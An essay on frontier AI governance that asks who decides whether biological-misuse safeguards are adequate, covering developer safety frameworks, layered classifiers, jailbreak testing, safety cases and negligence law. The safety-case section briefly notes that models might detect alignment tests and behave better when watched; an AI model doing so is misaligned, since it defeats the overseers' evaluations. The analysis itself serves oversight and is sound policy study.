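# Who decides whether frontier AI safeguards are adequate once a capability threshold is crossed

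## What has to be decided after a capability threshold is crossed

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what current systems can do, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Lawmakers need a more precise definition. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*).

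Many of these developers publish a safety framework, a document that names the abilities the company would consider dangerous in a model and sets out what it will do if a model turns out to have them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve. The frameworks are usually built from what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls if-then commitments, which require a set of safeguards if a model crosses a capability threshold. Anthropic explains its own commitments with an example from biology. If a model could help someone make dangerous weapons, the company should bring in stricter protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model without restrictions.

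The frameworks began as voluntary promises. They have since served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out. A threshold determines when safeguards are required, but not who decides whether they are good enough, or on what evidence.

### A novice and a biological weapon

OpenAI and Anthropic both have a capability threshold for models that could help someone with little training make a biological weapon. Developers and government AI institutes now treat a biological attack aided by such a model as a credible concern, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*.

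OpenAI and Anthropic both applied safeguards before they had proof that a model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI applied them to GPT-5's reasoning model while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help novices. Anthropic applied them to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could no longer rule out the danger. In one trial that Anthropic describes, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Those using Claude with its safeguards removed scored 63%, while those with only the internet scored 25%. The ratio was 2.53, slightly below the company's threshold of 2.8, and every participant still made critical errors.

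The evidence has changed since then. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined transcripts from a 2025 laboratory study and found that the models had often given novices wrong advice, while models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. By July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had placed all three models in a new family, including the low-cost ones, above the company's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk. For the leading developers, deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold is therefore mostly no longer the hard part.

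*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a plausible set of safeguards needed once a capability threshold is crossed. If a user asks for help with a pathogen, an input classifier (a separate model that screens messages) can block the request. If the request gets through, the main model's training should lead it to refuse. An output classifier then checks any answer before the user sees it. Repeated suspicious requests lead to a suspension and then a ban, and identity checks make it harder to come back under a new name. In the worst cases, a human reviewer alerts the authorities.

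To back up these layers, the developer looks for jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse, and patches the ones it finds. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new jailbreak that works across the whole topic. It also hires firms to look for jailbreaks on sale online, guards the model's weights, and vets customers it exempts from the filters. One life sciences company can use up to 10,000 exemptions.

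### Adherence, effectiveness and sufficiency

With the safeguards in place, people tend to ask whether the developer has "done enough". That phrase runs three questions together.

Adherence is whether the developer did what its framework promised. The evidence is mostly in dates, logs and settings. Some breaches are trivial, such as a round of tests that Anthropic (2026) says it finished three days late. A more serious breach lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, when, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company's biological filters did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where some 50,000 people had access to its models. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. A check on adherence should catch a failure like this, which a test of the filters' accuracy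 would miss.

Effectiveness is how well a safeguard works when someone tests or attacks it. Test results depend a good deal on which version of the model is tested, and they also vary with the questions and the day. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests in which SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risk, asked OpenAI's model for help evading the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on their orders. An early version with its classifiers off refused 2.1% of the requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. The versions with full production safeguards had refused every request from the start. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* used a different set of questions and found that this earlier OpenAI model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models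 refuse more than 90%. Scores can also change after launch, since SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days.

Safeguards are sufficient, or adequate, if the risk that remains after all this, called the residual risk, is low enough to go ahead. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) makes the same distinction between checking whether a company complies with its framework and checking whether the framework, as the company applies it, protects adequately against the danger.

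The answer to the first two questions can be yes while the answer to the third is no. A developer can promise little and keep its word. California's law allows this, because it holds a company to a framework whose methods the company chooses. A safeguard can also work as its designers hoped, and better than any competitor's, and still leave too much risk. A no to the first or second question doesn't imply a no to the third either. A three-day delay breaks a promise but hardly changes the danger, and when Anthropic searched the eleven months of unfiltered traffic, it found no clearly concerning misuse.

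Testers can measure how effective safeguards are. To decide whether they are sufficient, someone also has to infer how much harm the measured failures would lead to and compare that with a chosen limit. Few developers have defined such a limit in usable terms. Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve companies less than 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* permits release of a High-capability model once the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". The GPT-5.6 system card reports safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" those risks, but neither statement puts a number on what is sufficient.

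### A filter that stops 99%

An example with invented numbers shows how much this leaves undecided. If people send a model 10,000 requests a year for help with a biological weapon and a filter stops 99% of them, 100 get through.

Whether that is good enough depends first on how many successes it takes to cause harm. If one answer is enough, 100 people may now have what they need. If a novice needs 30 answers, a few persistent users could collect three complete sets from the same 100, but no one would have a complete set if the answers went to 100 different people. Suppose that one in every 1,000 people who get all the help they need carries out a mass-casualty attack. The table shows the result under limits of one expected attack per hundred years and one per thousand years.

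| Invented case | Expected attacks a year | Limit of 0.01 a year | Limit of 0.001 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer is enough; 100 people get one each | 0.1 | Too risky | Too risky |
| It takes 30 answers; three people collect a full set | 0.003 | Acceptable | Too risky |
| It takes 30 answers; 100 people get one each | 0 | Acceptable | Acceptable |

The filter blocks 99% of requests in every row, so even a perfect test would not show which row is accurate or which limit to apply. The 10,000 is a guess about how many requests people will make, not a test result, and with ten times as many, the first row rises to one attack a year. A better filter would help, but it would not settle whether the safeguard is adequate. At 99.9%, ten requests would get through, and the one-answer case would equal the looser limit but be ten times the stricter one.

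Clymer and colleagues work the same reasoning into a full safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Their estimate of yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts in a year, D the damage from a successful one, f(t) the distribution of time that people will put into an attempt, and p(t) the chance of success after time t. Safeguards enter by costing people time. Without them, a novice who makes Q requests a day gets through r requests in r/Q days. With them, the same progress takes r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time lost to getting around the safeguards. The developer then subtracts the risk that would exist with no AI model at all and compares the difference with a threshold, T.

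A test of the safeguards supplies only one of these quantities, E(r). The test uses a red team, people the developer pays to attack its own system. Experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the damage and people's persistence, while tests of the model's capabilities inform the chance of success. T is simply an input. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and concede that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can err on the side of caution. That seems the right way to treat the toy model, which is useful because it makes the guesses explicit.

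The number of answers a novice needs also determines how fast a developer must react. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard appears suddenly, but risk takes three months to exceed the threshold, so a developer that responds within a month keeps risk below it. The developer has that much time because the simulated attacker needs a long series of answers. A month would be far too slow for a harm that takes only a few requests, and Clymer and colleagues leave that problem open.

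Anthropic's actual argument relies on a similar assumption. In its February 2026 risk report, the company expected a non-expert to need dozens of queries over weeks or months, so it worried most about jailbreaks that work on nearly every question and leave the model's abilities intact. It said it could not be confident that a single session would give no meaningful help, and that it would have less confidence in its safeguards if short exchanges mattered. It judged the risk to be "very low but not negligible". The Next Web reports that in August, after discovering the unfiltered contractor traffic, Anthropic raised its assessment of the February risk to "low".

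Even if the number for T were agreed, someone would have to decide which risk to compare with it. Anthropic distinguishes the risk its models add to that already posed by other developers' models from the risk there would be if the whole industry behaved as Anthropic does. The risk its models add can look small just because other developers' safeguards are poor, and Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring against competitors could let standards fall across the industry. Someone must also weigh lower risk against lost benefits, a value judgement that red-team results cannot settle. Broader filters get in the way of legitimate biology, and on the separate threat of novel weapons, Anthropic doubts that pushing the risk to very low levels would justify the harm to research.

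### Who could judge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that third parties should ultimately determine which safety arguments are adequate, but it does not settle which ones. There are six candidates for this role, including the developer, and they differ in when they can act and how much they can see.

- The developer acts before release and can keep acting afterwards. It has the model, the test results, the usage logs and its own staff's doubts. In September 2026 OpenAI used this position to declare the safeguards on its Astra model sufficient for release, after the model had reached the company's highest threshold for cyberattack ability.
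- A court usually acts after harm, when someone sues. It sees the evidence that the parties bring and whatever it orders them to disclose.
- A standards body acts before release, perhaps years before, by writing general criteria. It need not see any particular model.
- A regulator can act before release if the law gives it a power of approval, and otherwise acts after a breach or an accident. It sees what developers publish or report, plus whatever the law entitles it to demand.
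- An auditor or other outside reviewer can act before release or at intervals afterwards, and sees what the developer shares. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before the public did. For METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that evaluation group received non-public material, and it concluded that the section did not adequately support its conclusion.
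- An employee can raise an alarm before release or after harm, and may know things that no outsider would think to ask about, though usually only about part of the company's work. California's law protects certain safety staff who report a substantial danger to the public, and Anthropic has an internal channel for reporting possible breaches of its policy.

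## How developers wrote their own tests of sufficiency, 2023 to early 2025

Developers became the judges of their own safeguards more or less by default, because they wrote the first frameworks before any law required one. According to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic tried out the first one that September. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December, and Google DeepMind (2024) published its Frontier Safety Framework the next May.

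Also in May 2024, 16 companies from the US, China, the Middle East and Europe signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK government announced that leading developers without a safety framework would publish one before the next summit, in France. The signatories promised to take advice from governments or independent watchdogs, but Tech Monitor noted that they had not agreed on a common definition of the thresholds for severe risk. Each company would define its own thresholds. Outsiders could check whether a company published its framework on time, but they had no shared standard for judging whether its limits were too loose.

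### The wording of the tests

Anthropic and OpenAI have both rewritten their tests since 2023. The table compares the main versions, including Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* from 2024 and the 2026 version, which is still in force.

| Version | Safeguards are good enough if |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | expert attackers "fail to elicit" information that "significantly enables catastrophic misuse" |
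| OpenAI, December 2023 | the model scores "medium" risk or below with its safeguards on |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | the system is "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized" |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | there is a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |

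The 2023 test was the one Anthropic could most visibly have failed. Under that test, world-class experts were to attack the system for at least "many dozens of hours" on each topic without getting seriously useful help. An outsider who got past the safeguards would have had some evidence that the company had passed itself too easily. But they would still have had to show that the answers were accurate, detailed and frequent enough to make a catastrophe significantly easier, and publishing the answers as proof would have been dangerous. Anthropic suggested that the effect could be measured by giving the model to one group of people, withholding it from a similar group and comparing how well they did.

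OpenAI planned to run the same evaluations on a model with and without its safeguards, and to release the model only if it scored "medium" or lower with the safeguards in place. In biology, "high" meant that someone with basic training could get enough help to create a threat, while "medium" meant that the model helped people who were already experts. Anyone with access to the released product could, in principle, have repeated the tests and disputed the score. They might not have been able to settle where "medium" ended, since OpenAI called its own levels "speculative", but the plan did set a maximum risk level for release.

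Anthropic made its test harder to fail in 2024. The test now required that attackers be "highly unlikely" to "consistently" obtain information that "greatly increases" their ability to cause a catastrophe, compared with "other available tools". A single jailbreak would no longer be strong evidence of failure, because it might not work consistently. The test also no longer specified dozens of hours, and in a footnote Anthropic declined to set a pass mark. It had a good reason, since how much a filter can safely let through depends on how quickly the company finds and fixes a leak, and a pass mark for the filter alone would therefore be arbitrary. But this means that an outsider who breaks the filter has shown only that one layer failed. Anthropic kept this test until February 2026.

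In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced "stronger requirements" for sufficiently minimising risk. Fortune (2025) described the update as more of a loosening, because OpenAI had previously refused to release anything above "medium risk" and would now consider releasing "high risk" models after taking appropriate steps. This comparison is a little misleading, because the 2023 ceiling applied to the model with its safeguards in place, whereas "High" in 2025 described the model's capabilities before OpenAI added safeguards. Either version allowed OpenAI to release a very capable model with good safeguards.

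The bigger change was that OpenAI now had to show a judgement that the remaining risk was small enough, rather than a score on a scale. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted online, called the standard for High models "super vague" and said it was very unclear how much assurance would suffice. That criticism seems right, because even if an outsider proved that some risk remained, OpenAI could reply that it had sufficiently minimised it.

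Google DeepMind summarises its aim as ensuring that "severe risks are mitigated" once a model reaches a dangerous capability level. That phrase is hard to test on its own, because almost any safeguard mitigates a risk to some extent.

### Who signs off

Anthropic set out its procedure in most detail in 2024. Staff wrote a Safeguards Report arguing that the company had met the standard. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then made the "ultimate determination". If they decided to go ahead, they had to share the decision and the report before the release with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on policy changes. The procedure did not require the board or the Trust to approve the release.

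Changing the policy took more people than applying it. The chief executive and the officer could propose a change, but the board had to approve it after consulting the Trust. If the wording was ambiguous, the company would follow the judgement of the officer or the chief executive until the next update, so these two executives largely controlled what the policy meant in a particular case. Anthropic also promised to commission an outside review about once a year, but the review would cover only whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether its safeguards were sufficient.

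OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, at first drawn from across the company, helps the leadership and the board prepare for safety decisions. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, the group is made up of company leaders, oversees the framework and recommends which safeguards a model needs. The 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* was the first with a separate governance section, which the analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* called "thin". The company still relied on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

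### What a safety case adds

Anthropic said safety cases helped inspire its 2024 changes. Unlike a list of installed safeguards, a safety case starts with a claim about the result, such as "this model will not significantly help a novice make a biological weapon", and breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support or undermine. For example, the developer might claim that it has identified the main routes to misuse, that its filters stop most attempts along those routes, and that it will spot a successful jailbreak before anyone gets far with it. The developer also has to state its assumptions and explain how the argument could be wrong.

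Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a long example about a different danger, that the company's own models might be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developer did not intend. The third of the argument's eight numbered claims is that severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour without Anthropic's knowledge is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this claim with its experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way it trained the current models, and the results of its alignment tests.

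Each of those four supports a weaker conclusion, either "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they support "very unlikely" only if they are reasonably independent of one another. If models can often tell when they are being tested and behave better as a result, that could weaken several of the four at once, and Anthropic lists this possibility among the argument's limitations. A reviewer can challenge the assumption of independence, which would be hard to find in a list of tests and filters.

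Someone still has to accept or reject a safety case. Under the 2024 policy, the Safeguards Report went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, so a better-argued report did not make the review more independent.

### Arguments for and against the developer as judge

There is a reasonable case for leaving the decision with the developer, which knows the most about the model and can act quickly. Outside rules may be out of date before they take effect. In 2024, Anthropic stopped asking even its own board to approve tests in advance, because the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to keep up.

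The science was also immature. In 2023 Anthropic said it had designed its tests to give warning slightly before a model reached the level of concern. The safety buffer was sixfold, measured in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. A year later Anthropic conceded that nobody could yet predict the right buffer with confidence. If a legislature had copied the number into law, the law would have required developers to meet a target they couldn't reliably measure.

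This is a good argument against fixing the methods too early, but a weaker one for letting the developer judge the result, because an outside judge could use current methods and look at the same evidence in confidence.

The main argument on the other side is that executives have a financial conflict of interest, because finding their safeguards inadequate may mean delaying a product their company depends on. Anthropic acknowledges that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". When it chooses outside reviewers for its risk reports, it excludes anyone who has a financial interest in the company or whose superiors have one. The same rule would exclude its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the decision.

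A developer can also change its own test, and some changes are sensible. After finishing one round of evaluations three days late, Anthropic extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, explaining that this would avoid rushed work. That may well be true, but when the only explanation comes from the company that benefits, outsiders have trouble judging whether it relaxed the test for a good reason or for its own convenience.

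The rules about competitors are more worrying. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not justify its own. It allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. By October 2024, Anthropic had said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act. OpenAI added a similar option in April 2025. The Decoder reported that OpenAI could use it only if overall risk did not increase.

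This makes some sense, because one company's restraint achieves less if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model. But it also weakens the promise just as competition makes it harder to keep, which is when outsiders would most want to rely on it.

### What the 2026 versions changed

Anthropic took the competitor argument further when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The "strong argument" test is now a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI points out that the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

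Anthropic now makes a narrower promise about its own conduct. For known biological and chemical weapons, it will keep protections at least as robust as those it already has, including filters no weaker than its first generation. It expects to meet the "strong argument" test as well, but does not guarantee it. The commitment to maintain existing protections is easier to check in one way, because someone with access to both the old and new filters could compare them. But protections as strong as the old ones may not be enough for a more capable model. For novel weapons, Anthropic recommends safeguards that would withstand even well-funded expert teams, while it plans to extend protections "at least as strong" as its current ones to more kinds of use.

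The recommendation becomes a commitment again in two circumstances. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development if necessary, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments for safety, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection. Anthropic decides whether either condition holds, and it expects it often won't have enough information to tell.

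"Highly capable" here means past the threshold for automating AI research, which includes doubling the pace of AI progress. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that Anthropic determined in November that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The day before, Anthropic had said that its newest released model probably had not met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk from them was low.

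Anthropic has changed its sign-off procedure less than its test of sufficiency. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other developers' models pose anyway, the board and the Trust must now approve it too. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an outside review, and it must approve the reviewers. The reviewers can publish their disagreements, but the policy gives them no power to stop a release.

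OpenAI has kept its wording, as its GPT-5.6 system card shows. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the new laws, and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation.

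## Reasonable care as a legal test of safeguards, 2024 to 2026

US courts already have their own test for whether precautions are adequate. Anyone whose activities create a foreseeable risk of injury must take reasonable care, which means the precautions a reasonable person would take in the same situation. If they don't, and someone is hurt as a result, they are negligent and may have to pay damages. Negligence is part of tort law, which deals with wrongful injuries. According to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), it is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. Courts can hear such claims without new legislation, as a 2024 Lawfare article pointed out.

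Legislators in California and New York tried to write a similar test into statute, which would have let the state act before an injury. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with such a test in June 2025, but the amended version, which takes effect in January 2027, does not include it.

### The wording and remedies of the two bills

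The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before releasing one, a developer had to "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" to prevent it from "causing or materially enabling a critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. A separate clause banned release "if there is an unreasonable risk" of such a harm.

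An earlier draft of the bill was stricter on paper. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) analysed the version from that June, which required a developer's safety protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that its models would not pose an unreasonable risk. The final text required reasonable care instead.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required large developers to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" and prohibited them from deploying a model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It did not use the word "care". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or through conduct by a model that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

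A developer could take every sensible precaution and still have a model that is too dangerous to release. The bans on release therefore come closer than the duty of care to addressing whether safeguards are adequate. But neither bill gave a figure for how much risk was unreasonable. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which defended the California bill, explained an unreasonable risk as one "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable".

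The remedies differed more than the wording.

| | SB 1047, final text | RAISE Act, as first passed |
|---|---|---|
| Who could sue under it | The attorney general | The attorney general |
| Penalty for a first violation | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model | Up to $10 million |
| Penalty for later violations | Up to 30% of that cost | Up to $30 million |
| When penalties applied | After harm, or an imminent threat to public safety | After any violation |
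| Court orders to act or stop | Yes | Yes |
| Damages | Yes, including punitive damages | None under the act itself |

The injunctions mattered most for safeguards, because a judge could have ordered a model kept off the market before it hurt anyone. The financial penalties were modest compared with the harms. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, SB 1047's penalty for a first violation would have been at most $20 million. The penalties in New York's amended act are smaller still, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

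### The four steps of a negligence case

Without either bill, a case would reach court as an ordinary lawsuit. If a novice got past a model's safeguards, made a biological weapon with its help and used the weapon, the victims could sue the developer. They would have to establish duty, breach, causation and damage.

Duty is probably the easiest of these to establish for people who suffer physical injuries, since the developer's own framework names this kind of attack as a danger. It is harder for people who lose only money. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. Current negligence law would give the customer nothing, because it rarely imposes a duty to protect others from purely financial loss. The victims of an AI-assisted bank hack could face the same problem. Ramakrishnan thinks courts should extend the duty to cover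 actions by models that would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them.

Breach means that the developer's conduct fell short of reasonable care, and a court would judge the safeguards at this step. It would probably compare the developer with a competent specialist, not an ordinary member of the public. *Operational Agency* (2026) calls this the "reasonable AI developer" standard and suggests that a court look at how robust the safeguards were, how humans oversaw the system, and what constraints the developer chose in training.

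To prove causation, the victims must show that the precaution the developer failed to take would probably have prevented the attack. Showing that the model was involved isn't enough. The developer can also argue that the attacker's crime, or the jailbreak that made it possible, broke the chain of causation between the developer's carelessness and the harm.

A negligence claim requires damage, meaning that someone suffered an actual loss, so negligence law doesn't cover many failures that a regulator would want to know about. For example, Anthropic left its biological filters off for its contractor traffic for eleven months. A court might well call that careless, but Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse, so there is no known victim to bring a claim.

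### What the Hand formula requires

The best-known account of breach comes from Judge Learned Hand, who in 1947 decided a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard to look after it. He reasoned that the owner should take a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, times the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that scholars dispute the Hand formula as a definition of negligence, but the formula makes the reasoning easy to follow. Most safeguards reduce a risk without removing it, so the relevant P in the formula is the amount by which the safeguard lowers the probability of harm.

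Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and the harm it guards against would cost $1 billion. If it cuts the yearly chance of that harm from 3% to 0.5%, it prevents an expected loss of $25 million a year (2.5% of $1 billion). That is more than the safeguard costs, so a developer that leaves it out is negligent. If it cuts the chance from 1% to 0.5%, it prevents an expected loss of only $5 million a year, and the developer can reasonably leave it out.

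Better testing would not necessarily settle which case a court is looking at, because a red team can measure how often a filter fails but not how likely an attack would be without it. Suppose tests prove that the safeguard stops five attacks in six, as in the first case. It is then worth $25 million a year if the chance of an attack without it is 3%, but only about $8 million if that chance is 1%. The developer owes the safeguard if the chance is above 2.4%, but not if it is below.

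We won't soon learn the annual chance of an attack from experience either. The chance of seeing no attack in ten years is 74% if the true annual chance is 3%, and 90% if it is 1%. Ten years without an attack would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower figure, and the models would be quite different by then.

The result is just as sensitive to the size of the loss. If the loss were $10 billion, the second safeguard would prevent an expected $50 million of harm a year, and the developer would be required to adopt it after all. For a pandemic that cost $1 trillion, a $20 million safeguard would be worthwhile if it lowered the yearly chance by one in 50,000. No one can measure a difference that small, so two honest experts could easily disagree about whether reasonable care requires the safeguard.

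B also includes costs to people other than the developer. If the filter in the first case blocked legitimate research worth $10 million a year, the full burden would be $30 million, more than the $25 million of harm it prevented. Ramakrishnan counts this as a strength of negligence, because a court can weigh benefits to people other than the developer. However, the court must then put a value on those benefits.

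Juries rarely do this arithmetic explicitly. They hear from experts and decide whether the developer behaved reasonably, so they can reach a verdict without the numbers, but the underlying probability remains just as uncertain. The formula also applies to only one precaution at a time. To address the question in the two bills' bans on release, a court would have to treat withholding the model as a precaution and count everything the public would lose without the model as the burden.

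### Industry custom and the developer's own framework

A court that can't estimate the risk directly is likely to look at what other developers do. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* observes that norms are already forming around red-teaming, risk analysis and outside audits, and that a developer could defend itself by showing that it complied with an accepted standard.

It might not be a complete defence, because of another of Hand's decisions, The T.J. Hooper (1932). Two tugboats had lost their barges in a storm. A working radio would have picked up the weather warnings, but tug operators did not generally carry one. Hand's court still held the tugs' owners liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and available precaution. *Operational Agency* applies the case to AI, arguing that developers have a duty to act on safety logs and risk assessments once these are available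 to them.

The same reasoning could apply to an omission that nearly all developers share, such as failing to define clearly how much risk they would tolerate. Under The T.J. Hooper, a court could accept that a developer's framework was no vaguer than its competitors' and still find the framework inadequate.

SB 1047 would have given courts four factors to consider: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, whether it was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. Under the bill, all four were "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer that fully followed a protocol as good as any other developer's could still have lost in court.

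Under ordinary negligence law, too, a developer's framework could become evidence of the care it owed. *Operational Agency* cites cases in which a manufacturer's internal risk assessments helped show which hazards it knew or should have known about. An AI developer that has announced that its model is above a biological threshold would struggle to argue that a biological attack was unforeseeable. Breaking a specific promise would probably hurt a developer most. A plaintiff could do much less with a vague phrase like OpenAI's "sufficiently minimized." Anthropic's 2026 policy might create a different problem for the company, because it recommends safeguards for the whole industry that Anthropic does not promise to meet alone. A plaintiff could present the recommendation as Anthropic's own view of what is reasonable, and Anthropic could reply that it described what would be reasonable if everyone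 else did the same.

If a careful risk assessment can become the plaintiff's best evidence, a developer has a reason to investigate less closely or write down less of what it finds. Ramakrishnan thinks this is one of the most serious problems with relying on liability, since society depends heavily on developers to discover new risks. He calls liability on its own "in certain respects perverse", and no change to the liability rules would fully remove this incentive.

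SB 1047 offered a partial answer by making documentation compulsory. Developers would have had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. A senior officer would also have had to sign a yearly statement assessing, among other things, the risk that following the developer's safety protocol "may be insufficient" to prevent a critical harm. Developers could still have written these documents defensively.

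California's later law, SB 53, has no duty of reasonable care, but the legislature wrote in its opening findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", in proportion to "the scale of the foreseeable risks" (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). Another finding describes published safety frameworks as an industry best practice. A plaintiff could cite both findings to suggest what a reasonable developer does, although neither creates a duty by itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained in November 2025 that nothing in SB 53 requires a company's commitments to reach any "level of sufficiency".

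### Objections to relying on courts

The most obvious objection is that a negligence case comes after the harm, which is too late if the harm is a pandemic. The usual reply is that the prospect of paying damages changes what companies do beforehand. Weil, a law professor, argues that liability directly addresses the main policy problem, that frontier developers create risks for other people without bearing the cost. In this view, a court needn't judge every safeguard, because the developer will anticipate what it would decide.

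But developers can only anticipate a standard if courts have explained it. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement and so produce no precedent. The first prominent chatbot cases have ended this way. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a mother alleged that her son's dependency on a roleplaying chatbot led to his suicide. According to Fathom, the court let her negligence claim proceed because she had alleged that the developers knew of the risks when they released the product. The parties then settled, as did those in four related cases, so other developers never learned what reasonable care would have required.

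A second problem is that the damages may exceed everything the company owns. A developer with $5 billion can't pay for a $100 billion catastrophe. If a $20 million safeguard would lower the chance of that catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, it would prevent an expected $100 million of harm to the world. But the company's owners can't lose more than the company has, so the safeguard would save them only an expected $5 million. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore least effective for the largest harms, which capability thresholds are mostly meant to address.

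Compulsory insurance could help, since insurers with their own money at risk might insist on better safeguards, but they may also refuse to offer cover. Ball recalls that uncertainty about liability in the 1980s left vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers and day-care providers struggling to buy insurance. SB 1047 would have let courts pursue affiliated companies that had structured themselves to avoid liability. That would have stopped a developer from hiding its assets, but wouldn't have ensured that it had enough to pay damages.

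Causation is difficult to prove for similar reasons to breach. Civil courts generally require a victim to show that the safeguard would more likely than not have prevented the harm. In the first Hand example, the safeguard would have prevented five attacks in six, so a victim could argue that it would probably have prevented this one. In the second, it cuts the chance of an attack from 1% to 0.5%, so it would have prevented exactly half of attacks, and the test requires more than half. A developer could also argue that the attacker would have found the information elsewhere. SB 1047 excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from other public sources.

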